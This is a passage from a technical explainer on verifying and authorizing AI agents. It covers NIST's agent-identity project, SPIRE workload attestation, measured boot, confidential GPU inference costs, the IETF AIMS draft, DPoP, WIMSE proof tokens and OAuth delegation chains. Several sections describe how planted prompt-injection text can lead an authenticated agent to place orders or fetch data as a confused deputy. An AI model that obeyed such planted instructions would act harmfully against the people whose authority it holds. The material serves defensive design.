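Ratios of machine to human identities vary far more. Otsuka and colleagues cite 144 to one, while the article Cisco paid for says only that many companies plan for a non-human population "several times larger" than their human one. Part of the gap may come from what each source counts. If the trading firm has 100 employees, a surveyor would find 0.03 agents per employee by counting configurations, 4 by counting running instances, and 1,000 by counting every instance identifier issued in a year. Non-human identities also include ordinary applications and other software, so neither ratio measures how many AI agents companies have.

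In August 2026, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the federal government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### NIST's project

In the February concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), Booth and colleagues asked which identity data are essential and how long they should last. They also asked whether to tie an agent's identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how anyone would enforce this. One candidate standard is SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to workloads.

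The paper limits the project to agents inside organisations, where the operator can see both the agent and the systems it uses. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. The scope therefore covers the trading firm's research agent but not a private customer's agent contacting a broker. The project also excludes models that only answer from their training data and systems that only look up documents before answering.

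NIST took comments from 5 February to 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran a separate consultation on agent security. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and Ericsson among the filers who support giving agents identities with their own verifiable credentials. It also finds a consensus that NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Some of these companies sell identity services and would profit if every agent needed its own identity, but their agreement is still useful evidence of what they are prepared to build.

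In their August blog post, Fisher and Galluzzo promised a second post, on design principles. That post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 27 October. Blog posts do not set requirements for products, and the practice guide that the concept paper names as the project's final output has not yet been published. In the description of his 10 November conference talk, Galluzzo refers to the demonstration project as planned. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is NIST's newer term for AI), has a summary of the comments and is open for feedback with no closing date.

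### Whether the agent needs an identity of its own

In the August post, Fisher and Galluzzo argue for giving each agent its own identifier, bound to its operator, mainly for accountability. Separate identifiers also let the broker block one faulty agent while the trader goes on working. Atsign, a company that commented on the post, gives each agent a name under that of the person or role it works for, so that a log distinguishes Alice's agent, acting on her authority, from Alice herself.

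Two industry coalitions made a similar case in the separate consultation. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that they called for records that clearly separate what a person intended from what an agent did, and that they consider this separation most important for high-value purchases.

Other writers begin with the person. *Our comments to NIST* (Wilkinson, 2026) summarizes Persona's submission, which told NIST that agent security starts with verifying the human. Persona sells identity checks, so the position fits its business, but it also fits the law, which holds people and companies responsible, not software.

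Heather Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, asks why a service wants to identify an agent. It may want to settle liability, keep out malicious requests or offer the agent a more efficient way to do business. It may also want to protect its income, since an agent that compares prices and buys the cheapest item never looks at an advertisement. These aims require different information, and some require no identity. As Flanagan notes, knowing which software sent a request is little help in deciding whether to allow it, and a service can confirm that an agent has authority without learning who granted it. A museum selling a ticket to an agent needs a valid payment, but not the name of the agent or its user.

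Liability is the best reason on her list, but an agent's identifier is not enough to assign it. If a travel agent of this kind exceeds its user's budget, the identifier helps show that the agent, not the user, made the booking. Deciding who pays also requires a record of the budget the user set and what the airline knew about it.

Flanagan's main concern is privacy. A browsing record might show that someone visited several airline websites, while an agent's instructions could reveal that person's medical condition, their budget and that they are flying to a job interview their current employer must not hear about. If the agent showed one permanent identifier to the airline, a clinic and a recruiter, the three could combine their records. Binding the identifier to the agent's operator, as NIST recommends, would make it easier to identify the person those records describe.

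An agent could instead show each service a different identifier, and only the issuer could link them, for example under a court order. Services could then no longer match records by identifier, though they might still match them by travel dates or a delivery address. But the issuer would know every service the person's agents had used, so users would have to trust it with more than any single website learns today.

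The two sides mostly have different agents in mind. NIST's project covers agents that an organisation runs on its own systems. The organisation already knows whose agents they are, so separate identifiers reduce privacy only slightly and make the logs far more useful. Flanagan's examples are agents that private people use with many unrelated companies. For these agents, a sensible rule is that a service should ask for the operator's identity only where it would ask a human customer for theirs. Under this rule, a broker would ask, since it has to know its customers anyway, but a museum would not.

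## Checking software and hardware before issuing a credential

Registration puts the trading agent on the firm's approved list, but every new instance still starts without a key. Another program has to verify that the new process is the approved agent before giving it a credential.

### The first secret

A new process has no equivalent of the passport an employee shows the personnel office before getting her first password. Anyone able to read the process's startup files could copy an API key left there, and keeping the key in a password store would require another key to open the store. Engineers call this the secret zero problem, because each secret needs an earlier one to protect it.

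Attestation avoids the problem by starting from facts that other software can observe, such as which machine the process is on and which program file it came from. The cloud company that vouches for the machine, or a chip inside the machine, still holds a signing key, so the blog post *workload identity in a hurry* (2026) slightly overstates the case when it concludes that "there is no first secret to protect". But the new instance never handles this key, and the firm doesn't have to deliver one to each of the 400 instances it runs on a normal day.

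### How SPIRE issues an identity

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for naming workloads and giving them credentials, and SPIRE is software that implements it. A central SPIRE server keeps a register of workloads and signs their credentials. A helper program runs on every machine. (The documentation calls this helper an "agent", although it has nothing to do with AI.)

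The trading agent runs in a container, a package holding a program and the files it needs. Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, places each container on one of the firm's 20 machines. The identity team registers this name for it:

`spiffe://firm.example/trading-agent-02`

The first part, `firm.example`, is the trust domain, the organisation whose SPIRE server signs the credential. The rest names the workload. The team also lists what SPIRE calls selectors, the properties a process must have to receive the name. In this example, the process must run in the `trading` section of Kubernetes, use the account `order-sender`, and have a container image with the hash that the firm approved.

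SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* sets out the sequence that follows:

1. **Node attestation.** When a machine starts, its helper proves to the SPIRE server which machine it is on. In Amazon's cloud, it sends an identity document that Amazon supplied, and the SPIRE server asks Amazon whether the document is valid. The helper then receives a credential of its own.
2. **Preparation.** The SPIRE server sends the helper only the register entries that apply to that machine. The helper creates keys for them, has the server sign the matching certificates and stores the results.
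3. **Workload attestation.** The new trading instance asks the helper for an identity over a local connection, without presenting any credential. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, looks up its properties and compares them with the selectors.
4. **Issue.** If all three selectors match, the helper hands over an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), in this case a certificate that ties the name to a key.
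5. **Renewal.** The helper replaces the certificate before it expires. According to KubeDojo's *Module 4.8*, a tutorial on SPIRE, the workload does not have to restart.

If each certificate lasts an hour, a thief who copies one and its key can use them for an hour at most. SVIDs also come as tokens, but one token format is a bearer credential, so the certificate is the safer choice for an agent that sends orders.

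Checking software and hardware before issuing a credential is established practice for ordinary software. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026) describes how workloads on cloud and container platforms already obtain credentials without managing long-lived secrets themselves.

### Loose selectors and a dishonest operating system

SPIRE's checks are only as strict as its selectors. The consultancy Encryption Consulting warns that without narrow selectors, any workload on an attested machine can claim any identity registered there. If the firm had listed only the `trading` section, a developer's test program running in that section would have received the trading agent's name. The section and the account describe how somebody started a process, and only the image hash depends on what the process contains. A guide from the certificate company Evertrust includes the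 image hash among the properties the helper can check.

All 120 trading instances match the same entry, so the SVID identifies their configuration but can't distinguish one instance from another. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from an Anthropic engineer, covers platforms that host many agent instances for each customer and gives each agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns to another agent.

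A more serious weakness is that the helper accepts whatever the operating system reports, and it stores the keys for every workload registered on its machine. An intruder who controls the operating system can take all of those keys. If all 20 machines are allowed to run the trading agent, an intruder can get a trading credential by breaking into any one of them. But at 20 instances per machine, the 120 trading instances fit on six machines. If the firm runs them only on those six and registers the trading agent's name only there, the SPIRE server never sends trading credentials to the other 14. To protect the six, the firm needs evidence that does not come from the operating system.

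### Measured boot

During node attestation, SPIRE can identify a machine by a signature from a key stored in its trusted platform module (TPM), a common kind of security chip. The signature doesn't show whether someone has replaced the machine's operating system since the firm installed it. Measured boot uses the same chip to detect this.

A computer starts in stages: built-in firmware loads a boot loader, which loads the core of the operating system. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the TPM. The chip mixes it into a register:

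$$r_k = H\big(r_{k-1} \,\|\, H(c_k)\big)$$

Here $c_k$ is the content of the $k$-th piece of software, $H$ is the hash function, $\|$ joins two values end to end, and $r_k$ is the register's value after the $k$-th update. The register starts at a fixed value when the power comes on. Software can add to it in this way but cannot set it to an arbitrary value.

Suppose an intruder has altered the boot loader. The firmware records the altered loader's hash in a register before the loader runs, so the loader cannot prevent the recording. To hide the change, the loader would have to find a further input that returns the register to its expected value, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

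To check the machine, the SPIRE server or another verifier sends it a fresh number, as the fleet server does when a drone logs in. The TPM signs that number together with the register's value, and the verifier compares that value with the one the approved software would produce.

Nothing measures the first piece of code, so the manufacturer has to store it where other software cannot change it. Together, that code and the chip form the root of trust. Measured boot lets an altered machine start and run normally, but the verifier can refuse it a credential. A separate feature, Secure Boot, prevents unsigned software from starting.

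The register records each piece of software as it loads. If an intruder exploits a flaw in the approved operating system an hour later, the register doesn't change, and the intruder can then read the trading agent's memory.

### Confidential computing

The company that owns a rented machine can normally read what its customers' software holds in memory. Confidential computing prevents this by having the processor encrypt the memory of a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with keys that the host's software never has. The processor also detects tampering with that memory and signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment.

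Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection must cover them too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system that combines Intel's version, TDX, with NVIDIA's. A verifier checks one signed report from the Intel processor and another from the GPU, and traces each signature back to the manufacturer. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after these checks succeed.

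The trading firm can then use the reports to decide whether to issue a credential. The new instance creates a key pair inside the protected area, and the processor includes a hash of the public key in the report it signs. Without that hash, an intruder could forward a genuine report from an approved machine and obtain a credential for a key on a different machine.

Engineers still disagree about how to make this link when the evidence passes through intermediate servers. In July 2026, two of them presented the IETF with a proposal to send attestation evidence in the headers of web requests, so that it reaches its destination even if the encrypted connection ends at an intermediate server. One participant objected that the evidence has to be tied to the session and pointed to a known vulnerability where it is not. A presenter replied that each request carries a unique number. Another participant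 considered the combination of platform evidence and keys very complex.

Other links between attestation and workload credentials are also at the draft stage. *WIMSE Extensions for Trustworthy Workload Identity* (Novak, 2026) reports an industry consortium's analysis of where the IETF's workload-identity architecture needs extending for confidential computing. In June, the working group's document list showed three individual proposals with "attestation" in their titles, none of which the group had adopted. A firm that wants an attested identity today can buy the hardware and run SPIRE, but it may have to build part of the connection between them itself.

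### Adding the model to the measurement

A launch measurement may not cover the model. Weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and operators often store them outside the container image and load them after the container starts. In that case, the processor can sign a correct measurement of the approved program even though the program then loads unapproved weights.

To close this gap, the measured program can hash the weights, the standing prompt and the settings as it loads them and add the results to the evidence. The verifier can then detect a different model, an older version with a known fault or a prompt that an employee has edited. If hashing runs at two gigabytes per second, a 100-gigabyte file takes 50 seconds. That is acceptable for a model server that runs all day but not for every agent instance, and IDPro's *Assembly Required* notes that most instances last only seconds or minutes.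 The firm can attest the model server once and let short-lived instances connect to it.

The trading firm can't complete these checks alone if an outside vendor hosts the model. The firm can hash its prompt and program, but it doesn't have the weights, so it depends on the vendor for evidence about them.

Updates cause most of the practical problems because each one changes the hash. The firm should therefore keep the agent's registered name the same across updates, but require an accepted hash before the agent can receive it. *Remote Attestation for Trustworthy Workload Identity* (Novak, Deshpande and Birkholz, 2025) proposes this approach for confidential computing. A workload proves what environment it runs in, then receives a credential containing a stable identifier.

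The firm still has to maintain the list of accepted hashes. If it installs a new model before adding its hash, the verifier rejects every updated instance at its next renewal, possibly during a trading day. The firm should add the new hash first, accept both versions while the update spreads, and then remove the old hash. If it forgets the last step, somebody can reinstall the old version and still get a credential.

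The list of acceptable values grows quickly if one hash covers everything. Suppose a firm has three prompts, two model versions, two container images and two firmware versions in use during an update. A single combined hash then has $3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 24$ acceptable values. Separate hashes need only $3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9$ entries, but a verifier that checks them one at a time will also accept combinations that nobody has tested.

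### What protected inference costs

Encrypting the traffic between processor and GPU takes time, which lowers throughput (the amount of text or number of requests the system handles per second). *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured this loss on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. Asad and Grunseid used the newer B200.

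| Study | Setup | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, language models | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 in Google's cloud, Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same machine type, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, the same model | About 3% |
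| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, serving software as shipped, commands sent singly | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software, commands grouped | Under 1% |

Wang and colleagues report larger figures, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the loss in speed by the protected speed, while the table divides it by the ordinary speed. Their users also waited 22% and 28% longer for the first piece of the answer.

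Much of the spread may come from software. Asad and Grunseid found that each command sent to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer under protection because the command channel is encrypted. They then simulated one step of text generation, which needs about 181 commands. The commands took 2.6 milliseconds without protection and 6.4 with it when sent one at a time, but 2.50 and 2.59 milliseconds when grouped into one submission. Wang and colleagues did not profile their system at this level, so their higher losses could come from software settings, the older GPU or both.

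Individual benchmarks can also be misleading. One of Asad and Grunseid's early runs showed a 16% loss on a task where the real loss was 2%, because the GPU had not reset properly after the previous test. For planning, Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity on similar machines and then testing with real traffic. Their larger model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests with protection and about 40 without it.

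These figures cover running a model in a protected area, not checking it beforehand. Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or start-up time, and Wang and colleagues give no figure for either. They also had Secure Boot switched off and do not claim that their setup was fully secure. A hospital that keeps one classifier running for weeks can ignore start-up time, but a firm that starts hundreds of protected instances before the market opens would have to measure it.

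### The AIMS draft

SPIRE and hardware attestation supply a credential, but an organisation still needs to fit it together with permissions, monitoring and rules. The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues describes how to do this for agents. It calls the whole arrangement an Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS, and divides it into eight components, each of which depends on the ones before it:

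| Component | What the draft proposes |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Exactly one workload identifier per agent, which may be a SPIFFE name |
| Credentials | Short-lived certificates or tokens that tie the identifier to a key |
| Provisioning | Automatic issue and renewal after a check of the agent and its surroundings |
| Authentication | Proof that the agent holds the key, per connection or per request |
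| Authorization | Existing OAuth standards |
| Monitoring and remediation | Logs, and shared warnings that can reduce or end access |
| Policy | Left to each organisation |
| Compliance | Left to each organisation |

The check in the third row, which the draft calls posture assessment, can use any of the evidence described above, from Kubernetes data to signed hardware reports. The result may determine whether the agent gets a credential, which identifier the credential contains and how long it lasts. The draft requires no particular kind of evidence, though it suggests using several independent kinds where the risk is high. This makes AIMS easy to adopt with existing systems, but a broker learns little from knowing that a firm follows it, because the firm may have checked a signed hardware report or only an account name.

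Under the draft, the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials. The software around the model keeps them and signs on its behalf, so an attacker cannot trick the model into revealing them. The draft also calls fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, a common solution that engineers should avoid.

The first version appeared on 2 March 2026 with four authors from Defakto Security, Amazon's cloud business, Zscaler and Ping Identity. Authors from OpenAI and Okta joined later. The first version proposed "a model", while the July version proposes "best practices".

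IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026) records an online meeting on 3 June where the draft was presented to WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), the IETF group that writes standards for workload credentials. Its presenters argued that AI agents are software and that engineers should add to existing standards only where something is missing. Paul Carleton said that companies using the Model Context Protocol ask about agent authentication in every conversation. Yaron Sheffer supported the work but said the text read like a "shopping list of standards". He wanted it to explain when the group's own methods are enough and when an organisation also needs OAuth.

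In July the authors asked the group to adopt the draft. Most of the recorded comments were favourable, though at least one came from a co-author. One participant opposed adoption at that stage because the draft mixed up definitions. Another doubted that every agent is a workload and asked whether a program with only a client name and a stored secret counts as one. This objection matters in practice because many existing agents are such programs. Their operators can use the draft to see what to move to, but its methods do not apply until they have moved.

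The working group had adopted the draft by 9 September, and its own document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, has replaced the authors' version. The adopted text is a starting point that the group can still change. The authors' last version, dated 6 July, was meant to be an informational document, which would describe good practice without setting a formal internet standard.

### Approved software that follows an attacker's instructions

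None of these checks detects prompt injection, because it leaves the approved software unchanged. If the trading agent reads a planted instruction, SPIRE still renews its certificate, and repeating the whole attestation would give the same result. The firm could also hash everything the agent has read, but it would have no approved value to compare the hash with, because the text differs from day to day even in legitimate trading.

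AIMS requires keeping credentials away from the model, so the planted text cannot extract the key. But the text can still lead the model to request an order, which the surrounding software then signs with the genuine key.

Attestation can still help investigators narrow down the cause of an incident. Suppose the broker questions an order placed under the trading agent's name. With an ordinary API key, the firm would have to consider a thief on an outside computer, a research instance with the wrong key, a substituted model and an edited prompt. If the key cannot leave the protected area and the evidence covered the weights and prompt, all four become unlikely. The remaining explanations are hostile input, a fault in the approved software, an intrusion after launch, or a failure of the hardware or the list of accepted hashes. Investigators can start by checking what the trading instances read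 that morning.

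## Proving identity and delegated authority with each request

A trading instance that has passed attestation holds a certificate and a private key, and it may send the broker hundreds of orders before the certificate expires. For each order, the broker must verify that the sender holds the key and that someone entitled to trade has authorized the order.

### Why a copied token works

Many web services accept a bearer token with each request. A broker that does this checks the issuer's signature and the expiry time, but not who sent the request. If the token ends up in a log file, anyone who reads the log can use it to place orders until it expires.

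Proof of possession adds a check that the sender of a token holds the matching private key. The issuer puts a hash of the agent's public key into the token, and the agent signs a new message with its private key each time it uses the token, so a thief who copies only the token can't produce the required signature.

The IETF standard *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* requires the agent to send its access token and a short signed document, called a proof, with each request.

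### One signed order, field by field

Suppose the trading agent sends an order for 100 shares. Its proof contains these fields:

| Field | Example | What the broker checks |
|---|---|---|
| Method (`htm`) | `POST`, the web command for submitting data | The request uses this method |
| Address (`htu`) | `https://api.broker.example/orders` | The request went to this address |
| Time (`iat`) | 14:30:05 | The proof is only seconds old |
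| Identifier (`jti`) | A long random value | No earlier proof used it |
| Nonce (optional) | A value the broker recently sent | It is still current |
| Token hash (`ath`) | Hash of the access token | It matches the token in the request |
| Public key (`jwk`) | The agent's public key | Its hash matches the one in the token |
| Signature | Computed with the private key | The public key verifies it |

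WorkOS, which sells login software, explains how these checks stop different thefts. A thief who has only the token can sign a proof with a new key pair, but the new public key will not match the hash in the token. If the thief copies the proof as well, the broker rejects it because it has already seen the proof's identifier. Sending the copied proof to the broker's withdrawals page also fails, because the proof names a different address.

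The broker has to store each proof's identifier for as long as it would accept that proof. If it accepts proofs up to 60 seconds old and receives 2,000 requests a second, it has to store 120,000 identifiers at a time. All its servers need to share the list, or a thief could replay a proof at one server after the agent had used it at another.

An intruder who briefly controls the agent's machine could sign proofs with future dates and use them after losing access. If the broker requires each proof to include a nonce and changes that nonce every few minutes, the intruder cannot prepare usable proofs more than a few minutes ahead.

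None of the fields describes the order itself, so anyone able to alter the request in transit could change 100 shares to 10,000 and the proof would still verify. Encryption normally prevents such changes, but only between the two ends of an encrypted connection.

### Mutual TLS, DPoP and WIMSE proof tokens

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts most web connections, usually with only the server presenting a certificate. In mutual TLS, the agent also presents one and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key, so the broker can attribute everything that arrives on that connection to the key's holder. SPIRE's certificates work for mutual TLS.

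Authenticating an agent through its connection fails when a broker puts a gateway in front of its order service. The agent's connection ends at the gateway, which opens a second connection to the order service. The order service can authenticate the gateway, but must rely on it to identify the agent that sent the order. Kasselman and colleagues list proxies, load balancers and some cloud platforms as places where this happens, and recommend authentication inside the request itself for such cases.

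A DPoP proof is part of the request, so the gateway can pass it on. WIMSE, the IETF group on workload credentials, has designed a similar method based on the workload's identity instead of an OAuth token. IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) defines a Workload Identity Token that ties the workload's name to its public key. The agent sends this token with a fresh Workload Proof Token, which it signs with the matching private key.

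According to IETF's *WIMSE Workload-Proof-Token* (2026), the proof contains the intended recipient, a unique identifier, an expiry time seconds or minutes away and a hash of the identity token. If the request includes an OAuth token, the proof also contains that token's hash. A sample in Campbell and Schwenkschuster's *Workload Proof Token (WPT)* (2025) adds the hash of a session token. These hashes prevent a thief from combining the agent's proof with someone else's token.

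WIMSE also has a profile of HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing selected parts of a web request. The profile requires the agent to sign a hash of the request's content, so the signature covers the number of shares.

| Method | What the agent's key signs | Survives a gateway | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | The opening of the connection | No | Everything behind the gateway |
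| DPoP | Method, address, time and token hash | Yes | The content of the order |
| WIMSE proof token | Recipient, expiry and token hashes | Yes | The content of the order |
| WIMSE message signature | Method, path, content and identity token | Yes | Any part the agent leaves unsigned |

Kasselman and colleagues note that the required signature covers the request's path, such as `/orders`, but not the host. The agent should sign the host as well, or somebody could relay the request to another server that accepts the same credentials.

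Unlike mutual TLS, the three request-level methods do not tie the signature to the connection, so a dishonest gateway could hold a signed order for 30 seconds and then forward it once. Every field would still verify, although the share price might have moved. Short expiry times limit the delay but can't eliminate it.

The trading agent would do best to use mutual TLS as far as the gateway and also sign the content of each order. The research agent only reads public filings, so mutual TLS or DPoP alone is enough. DPoP and HTTP Message Signatures are finished standards that a firm can use now, while the WIMSE formats are still drafts.

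### A system acting for itself

All these methods establish who sent a request. Proving the sender's authority requires separate evidence, which OAuth supplies as an access token. An authorization server issues the token, and a resource server, such as the broker's order service, decides whether to accept it.

The firm's reconciliation agent, which checks the broker's statement every night, acts for the firm and not for any individual, so it can use OAuth's client-credentials flow:

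1. The agent authenticates to the broker's authorization server. Kasselman and colleagues want it to use its workload credential here, not a stored password.
2. It asks for a particular permission, such as `statements:read`.
3. The server checks which permissions the firm registered for this agent and issues a short-lived access token that names the agent.
4. The agent presents the token to the statement service, with a DPoP proof if the server has tied the token to a key.

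No person logs in or approves anything during the flow. The hospital's X-ray classifier could get access to the image archive the same way.

### A system acting for somebody else

The trading agent must prove both its own identity and the trader's consent. The trader first logs in to the authorization server in her browser, so the agent never handles her password. She then approves the access the agent requests. The server sends the agent a one-time code, and the agent authenticates with its own credential to exchange the code for a token.

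Sometimes another program, such as the trader's portfolio app, already holds a token from her. The agent can then use token exchange. It sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the trader, and an actor token, which represents the agent. If the server's rules allow the agent to act for her, it issues a new token like this one:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.broker.example",
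  "aud": "https://api.broker.example",
  "sub": "trader-17",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://firm.example/trading-agent-02" },
  "scope": "orders:write",
  "exp": 1796398200
}
```

Here `iss` is the issuer, `aud` (audience) is the only service that should accept the token, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The first `sub` is the subject, the person whose authority the agent is using. The `act` entry names the actor, the agent using that authority. The broker can log both the person and the agent, and can block one without blocking the other.

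If the server left out `act`, the agent would be impersonating the trader, and its orders would look exactly like hers. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls for delegation to replace this practice. Kasselman and colleagues separate the user and agent differently, putting the user in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`. This works equally well for one agent, but `client_id` can't hold a second.

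### A chain of three delegations

Agents often pass work to other agents. Suppose the trading agent hires an execution agent to split a large purchase into small orders, and the execution agent uses a routing tool to send each one to the broker. Each should receive only the authority that its part of the job requires:

| Step | Recipient | Permitted orders | Other access | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
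| 1 | Trading agent | Any of 500 listed shares, up to $50,000 in total | Read prices and positions | 16:00 |
| 2 | Execution agent | Buy one of those shares, up to $20,000 in total | Read prices | 11:00 |
| 3 | Routing tool | Buy 100 of that share at no more than $50 each | None | 10:05 |

Let $P_{k-1}$ be the set of actions permitted at one step and $R_k$ the set that the next recipient requests. The server should grant only what is in both:

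$$P_k = P_{k-1} \cap R_k$$

If the routing tool asks to read the trader's positions, the server refuses because the execution agent never had that permission.

Making each grant smaller does not limit the total, however. The trading agent, whose own limit is $50,000, could give five execution agents $20,000 each, which would allow $100,000 of purchases altogether. The broker has to enforce a limit on the total, as it must when many small orders each avoid an approval prompt.

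Token exchange can record the chain by nesting one actor inside another. The routing tool's token would contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "trader-17",
  "act": {
    "sub": "routing-tool-03",
    "act": {
      "sub": "execution-agent-05",
      "act": { "sub": "trading-agent-02" }
    }
  }
}
```

The token lists the current actor first and the earliest last. Under the standard, the broker must decide access based on the current actor and the token's main fields, and treat the earlier actors as information only.

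The broker also cannot verify for itself that the trading agent hired the execution agent, or that the permissions shrank at each step, because the authorization server signs the whole token and the two agents sign nothing in it. If one server issued all three tokens, it could have enforced both conditions, and the broker only has to trust that server. But if the execution agent belongs to another company, that company's server may issue the next token, and the broker has to trust that server's record of the earlier steps.

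*Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns that delegation chains lack clear mechanisms for reducing permissions. WorkOS considers OAuth adequate for a single delegation but says longer chains remain an unsolved problem. For the broker to check a chain independently, each party would have to sign the narrower grant it passes on, together with a hash of the grant it received. The broker would need each party's public key, and the firm would have to reveal which agents and suppliers it uses.

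### Transaction Tokens and the two AAuth proposals

Transaction Tokens, an IETF draft, covers what happens after the order reaches the broker. Several internal programs may handle the order, such as a risk check, an order book and a ledger. If they all pass along the original access token, an intruder who finds that token in a crash report could use it to place a different order.

Under the draft, the broker exchanges the access token on arrival for a short-lived token that covers one transaction and can contain the trader's identity, the amount and a unique transaction number. Kasselman and colleagues explain that nobody can use the new token as an access token, for another transaction, or with a different amount. This would stop authority from growing inside the broker's systems. But the broker's server creates the new token from what it received, so the new token adds no evidence about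 the three earlier delegations.

Two other proposals are both called AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, and the other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth (Flanagan, 2026, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*).

Hardt's more ambitious proposal would give each agent its own identifier and a key for signing every request, without requiring it to register with each service first. The broker could then authenticate an agent it had never dealt with. But the signature identifies only the immediate sender, so tokens would still have to provide evidence of earlier delegations.

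Rosenberg and White address the narrower case of a customer who reaches an AI agent by telephone or text message and has no browser in which to log in and approve access. Their extension would let the agent collect identifying details in conversation and exchange them for a token, with safeguards against a model inventing details that match another customer. It would change how the first delegation in a chain happens, but not how later ones are verified.

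### The confused deputy

A correctly authenticated program can still use its rights for the wrong person, even when the whole delegation chain has been verified. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user who lacked that permission named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it.

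The reconciliation agent could make the same mistake. It can read the statements of every desk at the firm. If a junior trader asks it for another desk's statement, the agent may fetch the document with its own token. The request passes the broker's checks because it has the right key, a valid token and a permitted action, even though the trader could not have opened the statement herself. An attacker can also trigger such a request by planting instructions in a document that the agent reads.

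Mutual TLS and DPoP don't help, because the genuine agent signs the request. The most useful defence at this layer is to make the agent use the requester's authority. For the junior trader's request, the agent would exchange its token for one that names her as the subject. The statement service would allow only what both she and the agent may do, so it would refuse to release the other desk's statement.

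This defence depends on the agent's software outside the language model, which must record who made each request and choose the token accordingly. If the model chose the token, planted text could influence the choice.

The audience field prevents a related abuse. Suppose the agent sends a token to a price-lookup tool, and the tool's operator tries to use it at the broker. If the token names only the price tool as its audience, the broker rejects it. Kasselman and colleagues also warn against letting tools forward the tokens they receive. A tool that needs another service should exchange the token for a new one meant for that service.

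Narrower permissions limit the damage when these measures fail. NIST's August blog post points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a client request permission for one specific action instead of broad access such as `orders:write`. The trading agent could request authority to buy up to 100 shares of one company, and the server could prompt the trader to approve the request if it was unusual.

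Proving identity and delegated authority with each request doesn't help when a planted message leads the trading agent to make a bad purchase within the trader's own limits, because only those limits then cap her loss.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* notes that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by people with different permissions. If the reconciliation agent answers in a group chat, checking the requester's rights is not enough, because everyone in the chat can read the answer. The safest rule is to share only what every member may see, but then one junior member's permissions would limit what the agent can tell the whole group.

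### How deployed agent tools authenticate

Many agents reach other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server offers the agent tools for tasks such as searching a database or sending an email, and often has to log in to another service to provide them.

The first design of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no authentication. Its developers have since settled on OAuth 2.1 and require PKCE, which stops anyone who intercepts a one-time login code from redeeming it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* identifies two gaps that remained as of October 2025. Automatic registration allowed any program to sign up as a client, which created many anonymous clients. The protocol also did not fully standardize how an MCP server logs in to the service behind it, so developers often wrote their own solutions.

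The most widely quoted figures on current practice come from Astrix Security, which sells protection for machine credentials. In 2025 it examined about 5,200 open-source MCP servers and reported that 88% needed credentials. It found that 53% relied on long-lived secrets such as API keys, while only 8.5% used OAuth.

Astrix analysed published code, so its survey gave an abandoned project the same weight as a server with thousands of users and left out companies' private servers. Many of the secrets also authenticate the MCP server to the service behind it, rather than the agent to the MCP server. For servers that run on the user's computer, the protocol recommends reading credentials from local settings instead of using its OAuth procedure. The 8.5% figure therefore does not measure how many servers break the protocol's rules, but it is still good evidence that developers commonly build agent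 tools around stored keys.

In comments to NIST in March, the OpenID Foundation (2026) said the most pressing security threat to agent systems is people sharing their own credentials with agents. Sharing a session cookie, for example, bypasses the separation of subject and actor.

### NIST's final guidance on tokens

On 15 September 2026, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published final guidance on protecting tokens, Interagency Report 8587. It is voluntary and addresses federal agencies, cloud companies and their customers. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, summarizes its main requests:

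- Access tokens should last no more than an hour.
- Every token must name its audience, and services must reject tokens that do not.
- Organisations must never write tokens to logs.
- Organisations should replace the keys that sign tokens at least every 90 days in high-impact systems and every year elsewhere.
- In moderate- and high-impact systems, signing keys must stay in hardware-backed or isolated storage.

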